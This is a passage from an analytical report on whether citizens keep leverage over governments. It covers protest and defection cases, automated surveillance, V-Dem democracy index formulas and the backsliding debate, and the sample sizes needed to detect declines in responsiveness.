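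The estimated effect of protest began falling in the late 1990s, before facial recognition was in wide use, so automated surveillance can't have started the decline. But it may have made the decline worse, because surveillance makes organisers easier to find, especially when they rely on social media.

Foreign pressure may have mattered too. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, argues that after the Cold War, demands for human rights made it harder for unpopular governments to repress protesters, and that the United States and others are now less willing to make such demands. Unlike most of the other explanations, this fits both the rise in the 1980s and 1990s and the later fall. Chenoweth doubts that foreign governments ever had that much influence.

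### Have the easy targets already fallen?

The success rate could also decline because weak autocracies fell first. Suppose ten weak autocracies each have an 80 per cent chance of falling to a mass uprising, and ten strong ones each have a 20 per cent chance. If all 20 face an uprising, eight weak governments and two strong ones would be expected to fall, for a success rate of 50 per cent. If the ten survivors face another uprising, the expected success rate is only 32 per cent, even though protest is no less effective against any given government.

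Chenoweth considered whether a statistical effect of this general kind might explain the decline, but decided against it partly because armed revolts had also become less successful. Selection could also explain that, since the surviving governments would be harder for armed rebels to overthrow too. A better objection is that selection should make protest most effective at the start, whereas Dahl and colleagues found that its effectiveness rose in the 1980s and then fell. They also conclude that changes in regime stability can't account for the pattern. Selection probably explains some of the fall from the 1990s but not the whole pattern.

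### What the soldiers did

Recent uprisings show that a government can still fall when its security forces defect. In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. Police and paramilitary forces fired on them, and the United Nations human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died. On 3 August the organisers called on people to stop paying taxes and utility bills. On the night of 4 August the army's commanders decided that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. The next day the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India, before the unpaid taxes and bills could hurt her government.

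In Nepal in September 2025, police killed at least 19 people on the first day of protests against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day, crowds burned the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army did not mount a crackdown to save him. It took control of the streets that night, and its chief then negotiated with the protesters about an interim government. Thaler reports that the interim prime minister emerged from a poll on Discord, a chat service.

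Madagascar's government fell a month later, after protests over water and power cuts. CAPSAT, an army unit that had helped President Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009, urged other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds. Rajoelina fled, and a CAPSAT colonel took his place.

Stephan and Chenoweth's method would probably count all three as successes, because the protesters got rid of the leader they opposed. But soldiers who can decide whether a leader stays in power may also decide who comes next. Nepal held an election six months after its uprising, while Madagascar got a military ruler. A high defection rate can therefore indicate soldiers' leverage as much as citizens'.

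The 2020 protests in Belarus failed to remove Alexander Lukashenko. After he claimed victory in that August's presidential election, well over 100,000 people marched in Minsk, and workers walked out at a tractor factory and a potash company that earned much of the country's foreign currency. The strikes faded within weeks. The state owned the biggest factories, most employees were on fixed-term contracts, and the authorities sacked or arrested strike leaders. Some police officers resigned, but the riot police stayed loyal and Russia promised reinforcements. The government needed the strikers' output, but too few workers were able to stay on strike.

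### Which workers have leverage

In *Who Revolts?* (2019), the political scientists Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups took part in about 200 campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely to lead to democracy, particularly in fairly urban countries. This result was more robust for industrial workers than for the middle class. Campaigns dominated by peasants or soldiers did not make democracy more likely than it was with no campaign at all.

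Industrial workers can stop production that the government or its allies need, and factories and unions make it easier for them to act together. These workers may also want democracy more than soldiers do, so the study doesn't prove that their economic role gave them their influence. But one would expect this pattern if leverage depended partly on what people could withhold.

Charles Butcher and Isak Svensson found in *Manufacturing Dissent* (2016) that major nonviolent campaigns were more likely to start in countries where manufacturing made up a larger share of GDP. They argue that manufacturing creates large networks of people on whom the state depends economically. If machines replaced factory workers, manufacturing's share of GDP could fail as a measure of citizens' leverage, because it might stay the same or rise while these networks disappeared.

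The threat of a strike can sway security forces before any strike begins. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, trade unions called people to the parliament building and threatened a general strike. Chenoweth told Krugman that this threat persuaded the generals that the plan would fail. Parliament also opposed the plan, voting 190 to 0 to end martial law, and the commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators from the chamber. Even in a rich democracy, parliament's vote had force partly because soldiers and workers were unwilling to help the president ignore it.

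Strikes and boycotts can also turn business owners against a government. In South Africa, many white business owners began voicing support for the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. An owner whose factory runs without workers would have little to fear from a strike, but a boycott would still hurt the business if its customers took part.

The protesters in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar were mostly young, and many were students or had no steady job. They won without a long strike because soldiers would not keep killing them. People with little economic leverage can therefore still threaten a government, as long as the government needs people to carry out its repression.

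### When repression needs fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation could weaken that last source of leverage, the possibility that security forces will refuse orders, even if no soldier becomes more loyal. Suppose a president has 100,000 soldiers and police, of whom 10,000 would obey any order. A crackdown that needs 30,000 people would have to include at least 20,000 who might refuse. If cameras, drones and software cut the number needed to 8,000, the president can use only the loyal ones. A survey of the security forces would show no change in their opinions, and no one would defect, because the president would never give the order to those who might refuse.

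*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, is the best-known study of automated surveillance and protest. It examines Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems in the 2010s. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest. To test whether the systems worked, the researchers used the fact that people protest more in good weather. Good weather increased protests less in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is fairly strong evidence that surveillance reduced unrest, but those 2010s systems only recognised faces, and police officers still had to follow up what the cameras found.

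The evidence from later cases is mixed. In 2022, Moscow police used metro cameras to identify known protesters and detained some of them before they reached a demonstration. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law letting police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. A record crowd of at least 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police later said they would not punish them. Identifying 100,000 people may take little work, but fining them all could have caused the government more trouble than the march did.

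There is much less evidence about machines that use force. Israel dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, but people flew the drones. A remote pilot can refuse an order, but is far less likely than riot police to recognise a friend in the crowd. A government also needs fewer pilots than riot police, and with fully autonomous weapons there would be no pilot to refuse an order.

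Engineers could still refuse to build or maintain such systems. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company did not renew it. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. If a government can switch suppliers, engineers who refuse have less leverage over it than the police had over Milošević.

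### Indicators and their gaps

Researchers could use several indicators to follow these changes, but none of them covers most countries well.

| Indicator | What it could show | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign success rate | Whether mass protest still removes governments | Published data end in 2019; most countries have few campaigns or none in a decade |
| Defection rate | Whether forces obey orders against protesters | Exists only where there was an uprising; usually just a yes or no |
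| Days lost to strikes | How often workers withhold labour | Patchy outside rich countries; misses threats that worked |
| Soldiers and police per head | How many people the state uses for coercion | Leaves out many militias and private guards; some governments report nothing |
| Conscripts' share of the forces | How far the army draws on ordinary citizens | No standard long-run series; zero in countries with volunteer armies |

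Strike days are the easiest of these measures to misread. A fall could mean that unions have grown too weak to strike or that employers now concede as soon as a union threatens to. The official American series on major stoppages also leaves out strikes of fewer than 1,000 workers. The statistics don't measure what a strike stops, so 7,000 miners who could cut power to half a country count the same as 7,000 waiters. Few governments would want to publish an estimate of the output and services that each group of workers could halt, but it would be a better measure of leverage.

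Staff numbers are easier to interpret alongside budgets. If spending on the security forces rises while the number of soldiers and police falls, the government may be replacing people with equipment. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces without having more soldiers, so this pattern could also appear without automation.

Conscription is expanding in parts of Europe. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Latvia and Croatia have reintroduced it and Denmark has extended it to women. These governments have decided they need more of their citizens as soldiers, even though drones have changed warfare. Their dependence on citizens is growing for now, at least by this measure.

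## Democracy indices and the slow growth of executive power

Elected leaders who want to keep power can weaken the courts, parliaments and newspapers that might stop them, mostly by lawful means and over several years. They seldom need soldiers to fire on a crowd. Political scientists try to track this weakening with democracy indices. The most detailed ones come from V-Dem, the database that supplied the accountability scores for the African research on taxation.

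### How V-Dem produces a score

V-Dem relies mainly on experts. *V-Dem Methodology v16*, by Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), explains that the project tries to have at least five of them answer each question about each country. About 85 per cent of the experts are academics, and about two thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate. V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because some governments might punish them.

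Experts answer questions about particular practices, such as violence during an election campaign, rather than rating democracy as a whole. Most questions offer a few set answers. For election violence, these range from 0 (widespread violence with many deaths or refugees) to 4 (a peaceful election). Experts also state how confident they are in each answer.

One expert may give a 2 where another would give a 3, so a statistical model estimates how strict each expert is. It can do this because many experts also rate the same imaginary countries, and about one in eight rates a second real country. Suppose two experts both give a country a 2 for election violence, but the first gave an imaginary country a 1 and the second gave it a 3. The second expert is evidently more lenient, so the model treats that expert's 2 as the worse rating. The model also gives less weight to experts whose answers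 tend to move in the opposite direction from their colleagues', and its estimates are more uncertain where experts disagree.

The model compares experts with one another, so if they all became stricter in the same years, its estimates would probably show a false decline in democracy.

### The formulas

The Electoral Democracy Index has five parts, each running from 0 to 1: whether officials are elected ($O$), clean elections ($C$), freedom of association ($A$), the share of adults with the vote ($S$) and freedom of expression ($X$). Researchers establish $O$ and $S$ mostly from facts, while the other three come from experts' answers. The index is the average of a product and a weighted mean:

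$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(O \times C \times A \times S \times X) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{O}{8} + \tfrac{C}{4} + \tfrac{A}{4} + \tfrac{S}{8} + \tfrac{X}{4}\right)$$

The product gives a country a low score when any one part is weak, since a vote is worth little if the count is fraudulent. With the weighted mean, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another.

The Liberal Democracy Index combines $E$ with a liberal component, $L$, the average of three scores: (1) equality before the law and individual liberty, (2) judicial checks on the executive, and (3) legislative checks on the executive.

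$$D = 0.25\,E^{1.585} + 0.25\,L + 0.5\,E^{1.585}L$$

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would score exactly 0.5.

The table works through an invented country whose government first censors the press and then weakens the courts and parliament.

| | At first | Press censored | Courts and parliament also weakened |
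|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials and suffrage (each) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean elections and association (each) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Electoral Democracy Index ($E$) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Liberal component ($L$) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Liberal Democracy Index ($D$) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The electoral index falls by 0.11 although the elections themselves have not changed. Censorship also lowers the liberal index, because that index includes $E$.

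### Freedom House and Polity

Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries out of 100 on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. Its analysts agree on the scores in meetings, whereas V-Dem's experts answer separately. Polity, an older academic project, rates countries from −10 to 10 on how they choose their leaders, what limits those leaders face and how open political competition is.

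V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights rating and at 0.85 with Polity's main score. These correlations are high mostly because countries such as Denmark and North Korea are so far apart. They are weak evidence that the indices will agree when a democracy gets slightly worse.

### Executive aggrandizement

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo used the term "executive aggrandizement" for elected leaders weakening the checks on their power one after another, often by legal means. Executive aggrandizement has largely replaced the coup as the way democracies end. According to research by Milan Svolik, executive takeovers accounted for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and, more recently, for about 90 per cent. This larger share doesn't show that breakdowns have become more common.

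Democracy indices can easily score a ruler who shuts down parliament, as Kuwait's did in 2024. Executive aggrandizement is harder to score because each step is usually legal, looks small and could in principle be reversed. A government might change the retirement age for judges or the way a media regulator is chosen, and each new rule may already exist in some respectable democracy. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a government assembled from such rules a "Frankenstate", and argues that checklists miss it because they examine the rules one at a time.

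Rounding can also hide small steps. If an expert thinks that each of three laws takes 0.2 off a perfect 4 for judicial independence, the rounded score stays at 4 after the first two laws and drops to 3 only after the third. V-Dem reduces this problem by using several experts, who won't all change their answers at the same point.

Courts matter most when parliament has stopped resisting the government, because no other check is left. But V-Dem's liberal component is a simple average, so losing the courts at that point lowers it no more than losing them while parliament still resists.

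### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary's April 2010 election. This gave it two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution on its own. The table lists the main changes alongside what the indices recorded.

| Year | Main changes | Index movements |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz takes control of nominations to the Constitutional Court, restricts the court's review of budget laws and creates a new media regulator | V-Dem's current series begins a steep fall |
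| 2011 | Parliament adopts a new constitution, enlarges the Constitutional Court and rewrites the election law | Freedom House lowers its civil liberties rating by one step |
| 2012–13 | A lower retirement age removes more than 200 judges; a constitutional amendment further limits the court | V-Dem's scores keep falling |
| 2014 | Fidesz keeps its two-thirds majority with about 45 per cent of the vote | Measures of election losses record a win for the incumbent |
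| 2018 | Fidesz wins another two-thirds majority | Freedom House moves Hungary from "free" to "partly free"; V-Dem classes it as an autocracy that holds elections; Polity still gives it a perfect 10 |

V-Dem's scores appear to show Hungary's decline earlier than other indices do, but V-Dem produced those scores in hindsight. Its first round of data collection ran from March 2012 to autumn 2013, so nobody could have seen the 2010 drop in Hungary's score as it happened. V-Dem also recalculates its entire dataset every year, including past years. Historians can therefore use the current series to date the decline, but not to establish what warning people had at the time.

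Election results gave a warning even later. Voters had removed the Socialists in 2010, so until April 2014 Hungary's most recent election counted as a defeat for the incumbent. During those four years Fidesz replaced the constitution and gained control of most of the institutions that could have stopped it. *Aziz Huq Responds* describes this order as a standard playbook, in which leaders disable the courts and legislature before they tilt elections in their own favour.

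Hungary's change to the judges' retirement age shows why "reversible" can be misleading. The EU's highest court ruled against the change in November 2012, and Hungary amended the law. But the government had already filled many of the vacant posts, and few of the judges got their old positions back.

### Declaring an episode of autocratization

V-Dem's researchers use "autocratization" to mean a substantial decline in a country's democracy score, whatever its starting level. In their *Episodes of Regime Transformation* dataset, an episode begins when the Electoral Democracy Index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends if the index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 in total, or if five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01.

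These rules filter out noise but delay detection. A country whose score falls by 0.02 a year qualifies only in the fifth year, though researchers then date the episode from the first. If the decline stops after four years, the country never qualifies.

The rules have a more serious gap in detecting executive aggrandizement because they use the electoral index, which leaves out the courts' and parliament's checks on the executive. If the invented country's elections and press stayed at their initial levels but its liberal component fell from 0.90 to 0.30, its liberal score would halve, from 0.74 to 0.37, without starting an episode. But governments that capture the courts usually put pressure on the media too, so most would eventually meet the threshold.

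### Is the world becoming less democratic?

In 2024 a dispute broke out over whether experts had exaggerated the worldwide decline in democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for the decline in facts that qualified people would record the same way, such as who won an election, and found little sign of it. Incumbents lost elections at about the same rate as in the late 1990s, and the winners' share of legislative seats had, if anything, fallen.

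Formal limits on executives had not weakened either. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay in office in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. None of the attempts took place in a full democracy. The evidence on the press was mixed. Governments had jailed more journalists since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

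Little and Meng think experts' standards have probably changed. Academic work and news reports about "democratic backsliding" multiplied during the 2010s, and an expert who constantly reads about Hungary may judge other countries more harshly. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, adds that this may happen because people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind.

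Little and Meng also considered whether leaders had become subtler in undermining democracy. They argue that leaders would then be winning elections more often, because leaders control the media or the election authorities to avoid defeat. This is a good argument over a long enough period, but several years can pass between the first attacks on the courts and the next election, as happened in Hungary. Leaders may also cheat more while becoming less popular, which would leave the rate of defeats unchanged. Little and Meng accept that this is possible but know of no evidence for it.

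### The replies

V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues). Their first objection, a conceptual one, was that recent leaders have mostly attacked the press, civil society and the courts, which election results capture poorly. Formal rules can even suggest that democracy is improving when it is declining. The researchers note that Turkey adopted term limits while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was centralising power.

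They also found problems with the countable facts. On one seven-point scale of competition for the legislature, the first five points all describe parliaments where the opposition has no seats, so a democracy could deteriorate a great deal before its score changed. About 43 per cent of the yearly country records lacked at least a quarter of the facts. Coding the facts also sometimes takes judgment. In a widely used dataset on elections, two people coding the same case agreed on average 83 per cent of the time.

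A measure can be easy to repeat and still be inaccurate. A rule that counted every country with "democratic" in its official name as a democracy would give everyone the same results, but it would misclassify North Korea. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, likewise distinguishes several aspects of objectivity in this dispute.

Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs of growing pessimism among raters. General pessimism should have lowered scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the electoral index clearly fell in only 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and did not change significantly in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression were also more likely to fall than scores for vote buying. This is fairly good evidence against pessimism that affects every country and question equally, but weaker evidence against pessimism that mainly affects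 judgements about the press, or about countries where the news is already bad.

V-Dem also lets experts revise their old answers. If experts had become harsher, many might have lowered their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 per cent changed any answer on a given question after 2019, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. But experts could still have judged recent years more strictly without correcting their older ratings.

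The other replies were similarly divided. Freedom House's response, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses. Levitsky and Way, in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, agreed with Little and Meng about the global trend but named Hungary, India and Poland as countries that had become less democratic. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by a team that included two V-Dem researchers, estimated democracy scores from countable facts alone and found either no change or a modest decline.

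Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that nobody had disputed their central finding about elections. They added that no test had yet examined the bias they proposed, which was that the standards of all experts had changed over time. Knutsen and colleagues had conceded that V-Dem's model probably couldn't correct for such a change.

### Testing the experts

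Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tried to test this bias with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest did so in the opposite order. If gloom about the world affects judgements of particular countries, the first group should have been gloomier about their own countries.

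On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), the first group rated their own country's democratic trend at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thinking about global democracy first did make people gloomier about trends in local restaurant quality, lowering the average rating from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their general mood from affecting their judgments about their own subject.

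The result is reassuring but not decisive, because one survey question is a weak treatment for people who have read about democratic decline for years. The margin of error also allows for an effect of up to 0.11 on their view of democracy, larger than the effect on restaurants.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' outlook with how their ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that replacing the mostly pessimistic experts with equally optimistic ones would change the average trend by about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, which they regard as minor. But the ratings fell by only about 0.03 on average, so if the link between outlook and ratings were entirely due to bias, neutral experts might have recorded no average decline. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole link, because someone who watches democracy decline at home has good reason to be pessimistic about the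 world.

A bias of this size could matter a great deal for the world average, because V-Dem's liberal index, averaged across countries, has fallen by only about 0.04 since its peak in 2012. But the bias is much too small to explain a fall like Hungary's, so the indices are more reliable for large changes in one country than for small changes in the world average.

### One dataset, two accounts

*Democracy Report 2026*, by Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) at the V-Dem Institute, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It reports that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, and that democracy for the average citizen is back at its 1978 level. The steering committee of the wider V-Dem project, writing about the same data, says that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

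Both statements can be true because they use different averages. The report's headline weights countries by population, so a fall in India's score counts roughly 150 times as much as the same fall in Hungary's. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995, not 1978. Weighting by population is useful for describing how many people live under each kind of government. The equal average is better for finding out whether governments in general are escaping their citizens' control, because a few experts' views of India and China can't dominate it.

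### The American score for 2025

The United States had the largest fall of 2025. Its liberal democracy score dropped from 0.75 to 0.57, or by 24 per cent, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Of the more than 25,000 yearly changes V-Dem has recorded since 1789, only 36 were larger falls. V-Dem's uncertainty range for 2025, 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the previous year's score.

Checks on the president weakened most. The score for legislative checks fell by a third, to its lowest level in over a century, according to Nord and colleagues. Experts also gave much lower ratings for freedom from media censorship and for academic and cultural freedom.

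The Electoral Democracy Index also fell, from 0.84 to 0.74, although Nord and colleagues describe the electoral parts of American democracy as stable. The fall came largely from freedom of expression, as in the invented country. V-Dem's formula and the published scores imply that the liberal component fell from about 0.89 to 0.74. That change alone would have lowered the Liberal Democracy Index to about 0.66, and the fall in the electoral index alone would have lowered it to about 0.65, so each accounts for roughly half of the decline.

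V-Dem asks its experts about the conduct of elections only in years when a country holds them. They had no new election to rate in 2025, so that year's election scores repeat the ratings for 2024. The stable scores are therefore not evidence that elections were safe in 2025.

### Doubts about the American ratings

Experts have produced implausible scores for the United States before. Polity cut its US rating from 10 to 8 after Donald Trump's election in 2016, to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020. Little and Meng point out that even the 8 was lower than the country's score when Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, and that the 5 matched the scores of Somalia and Haiti.

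V-Dem's latest figures are open to a similar objection, because they put American democracy back at its 1965 level. For much of that year, Southern states still kept many Black citizens from voting. Nord and colleagues acknowledge that the situation is fundamentally different now. An index can give the same score to a country with strong checks but a restricted vote as to one with a universal vote but weak checks, so the score alone can't show which problem a country has.

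The ratings should also be read with caution because most of the experts are academics, and universities were among the institutions in conflict with the administration. Academic freedom was one of the indicators that fell furthest. The conflict could have made the experts harsher judges, but it also gave them first-hand knowledge. V-Dem has found that experts tend to rate their own countries more severely than outsiders do, although a tendency already present in 2024 would not explain a sudden drop in 2025.

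Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists founded in 2017, regularly asks academics at American universities to rate the country's democracy out of 100. Their average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, much sooner than an annual index could have registered a change. But the drop doesn't independently confirm V-Dem's score, since both projects ask political scientists.

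*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), written mostly by members of Bright Line Watch, found that the academics most engaged with the subject, and those who also worked for V-Dem, were no more pessimistic than their colleagues. V-Dem therefore doesn't seem to attract unusually pessimistic people, though the whole profession could still be too pessimistic.

The Democratic Erosion project catalogues individual attacks on democratic institutions, and acts of resistance to them, instead of recording overall impressions. According to its guide to measurement (Democratic Erosion, 2025), such records are hard to add up into scores for comparing countries. But they work well for tracking executive aggrandizement, because a reader can see which law or dismissal came first and dispute a particular entry without knowing how strict an anonymous expert was.

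V-Dem's data for 2026, which should appear in March 2027, will include new ratings of American elections, based on the November midterms. Each release describes countries as they stood on 31 December, so the 2026 data will not cover the new Congress, which takes its seats in January. If that Congress investigates the president more vigorously, the score for legislative checks will not reflect it until the 2027 data come out in 2028.

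## Whether the measures would register a loss of leverage without a seizure of power

An invented country shows which of the existing measures would register a gradual loss of leverage.

The country changes no laws over twenty years. Its elections stay clean, its judges stay independent, and governing parties lose about half of elections and leave office when they do. Machines take over much of the work, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Tax rates stay at 40 per cent on labour, 20 on capital and 15 on consumption, as in the earlier example of a government's budget. The police come to rely on cameras, drones and software.

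### Twenty years of readings

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-derived revenue share | 55% | 51% | 48% | 40% | 32% |
| Revenue from the three largest firms | 3% | 5% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Households' net contribution (% of value added) | 6 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| People needed for a crackdown | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| People who say tax cheating is never justifiable | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
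| Majority-backed policies adopted | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| V-Dem's rating of the main revenue source (0 to 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The fiscal measures change from the start because they track payments between households and the state. The benefits and services households receive stay at 30 per cent of value added, while the taxes they pay fall from 36 to 24 per cent. By year 15, households receive more from the state than they pay in.

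As in the earlier example of a crackdown, 10,000 of the country's soldiers and police would obey any order, so by year 20 the government no longer needs anyone who might refuse. This may be the most important change in the table, but outsiders would probably miss it, because governments don't publish such figures and outsiders would see only that the police were buying more equipment.

If citizens lost leverage without a seizure of power, tax morale would stay flat because people's views on cheating on taxes wouldn't have changed. The policy adoption rate would stay flat because the government would still do what most people want, whether or not it had to. With no uprisings, researchers would have no success rate or defections to record. Strike days would probably fall, but the decline alone wouldn't show what caused it.

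The Liberal Democracy Index doesn't change because its components describe institutions, and none of those institutions has changed. The indices published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, would probably change little for the same reason. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (Tufis and Hudson, 2026) groups their 155 indicators under representation, rights, rule of law and participation.

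A few democracy scores might move. If cameras made people afraid to criticise the government, V-Dem's experts would probably lower their ratings for freedom of discussion. The egalitarian component of V-Dem's Egalitarian Democracy Index is based on ten ratings (V-Dem 2026). One concerns how evenly rich and poor share political power, and experts might lower it as wealth shifted to the owners of machines. But another is higher for countries whose benefits go to everyone instead of only to the poor, so the index could rise if the government introduced a universal basic income, even while citizens were losing leverage.

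Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. In the invented country, this figure would rise throughout. It would show how much of the economy ran without people, but not whether the government still needed them.

### V-Dem's question about revenue

V-Dem does ask its experts where each government gets its money. According to the codebook published by V-Dem, they choose the central government's main source of revenue from five answers:

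| Answer | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the state can't raise revenue to finance itself |
| 1 | Loans and foreign aid |
| 2 | Assets the state controls, such as natural resources and public monopolies |
| 3 | Taxes on property and trade |
| 4 | Taxes on transactions, income, corporate profits or capital |

The top answer covers both a government that depends on taxes from wages and one that depends on taxes from AI companies. *Position* warns about a move from the first to the second, but the rating would stay at 4.

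If the government nationalised the AI companies and funded itself from their profits, the answer would drop to 2. Yet the government would need its workers just as much as if it had taxed the same profits heavily. The question seems better suited to its original purpose, describing how states have financed themselves since 1789, than to this one. The answers also don't affect any of V-Dem's democracy indices.

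V-Dem also has questions that come much closer to measuring dependence. Experts identify the groups a regime relies on to stay in power, meaning those whose loss of support would substantially raise the chance of its falling. The options include business elites, the military and "urban working classes, including labor unions". Experts also identify the group that could most affect the regime's survival if it mobilised, whatever its current opinion of the regime. A shift in their answers from "urban middle classes" to "business elites" would be a real warning.

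V-Dem defines "regime" in these questions as the rules for choosing leaders, so in a democracy the experts are judging who could bring down the system, not who can influence the government of the day. They also estimate what share of adults belong to the supporting groups, but the highest answer is "more than 30 percent". A democracy that once needed the support of 90 per cent of its adults and now needs 35 per cent would get the same rating as before. The democracy indices also leave these answers out.

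### Why quiet streets reveal so little

Citizens' leverage would be easier to measure if they used it more often, but they rarely have to carry out a credible threat. Clark and colleagues show why with a game-theoretic model of exit, voice and loyalty. A government decides whether to take something, such as a benefit, from its citizens. If it does, they protest, put up with the loss or exit. The government is dependent if it values their continued cooperation more than what it could take. The citizens have a credible threat if exit would leave them better off than putting up with the loss.

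The table shows what happens when each side knows the other's position.

| | Citizens have a credible threat | Citizens have no credible threat |
|---|---|---|
| Government is dependent | It leaves the benefit alone | It takes the benefit, and they put up with it |
| Government is not dependent | It takes the benefit, and they exit | It takes the benefit, and they put up with it |

Nobody protests in any of the four cases. Strong citizens don't need to and weak ones would gain nothing by it, so the difference between them shows in whether the government takes the benefit. Clark and colleagues compare this with research on war, where crises occur only after deterrence has failed. A researcher who studied only crises would underestimate how well deterrence works, and one who studied only protests could likewise underestimate citizens' leverage.

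A lack of protest can be misleading, as it was in East Germany. East Germans mostly put up with communist rule for decades, and most observers thought the government was stable and had little need of its citizens' support. In May 1989 Hungary began opening its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Mass protests followed, and in November the government opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the government had depended on its citizens all along. But the new exit route was not the only change, because the Soviet Union had also made clear that it would not send troops to save the regime.

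The game also suggests that leverage could shrink a long way before the government cut any benefits. Suppose a benefit costs the government 10 billion a year, and citizens could withhold cooperation worth 30 billion. Automation reduces the value of their cooperation to 20 billion, then to 12 billion. The government would still lose by cutting the benefit, so it keeps paying, even though citizens' leverage has fallen by 60 per cent. When the value falls to 8 billion, the government gains by cutting it.

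A benefit can survive after citizens have lost their leverage, because a government may go on paying out of habit or decency, or because it hasn't noticed that it could stop. Survival would be good evidence of leverage if governments were purely self-interested, since such a government would cut the benefit as soon as citizens lost their leverage.

### How much data it takes to detect a decline

Now suppose that the invented country's government does become less responsive, and the share of majority-backed policies it adopts falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The number of policies that researchers need from each period to detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

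$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change that didn't happen to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 0.50 to 0.40, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 policies before the fall and 385 after it.

Gilens and Page's American data contain 1,779 proposals from 22 years, about 81 a year. At that rate, 385 proposals take nearly five years to collect, or almost ten if only half of proposals have majority support. Gilens and Page also allowed each proposal four years to become law. Even if collection took only five years, researchers would not have their answer until about nine years after the decline began.

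Smaller declines are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent requires about 1,560 policies in each period, or 19 years of data before the fall and 19 after it. The formula also assumes that each policy is a separate piece of evidence, but governments often decide several together, so the real numbers would be higher. Few countries poll their citizens on as many proposals as the United States does.

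Elections are far too rare for this kind of test. If the chance that a governing party loses an election fell from 50 to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 55 elections from before the drop and 55 from after it to detect the change. At one election every four years, each set would take 220 years. The invented country holds only five elections in its twenty years. Even if its governments had become unbeatable and won all five, a government with a 50 per cent chance of losing each election would also win all five one time in 32.

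Researchers could pool elections from several countries. The 38 OECD members together hold perhaps nine or ten national elections a year, so collecting 55 would take about six years. But these elections are not independent either, as governing parties' simultaneous losses in 2024 showed.

### False alarms and missed declines

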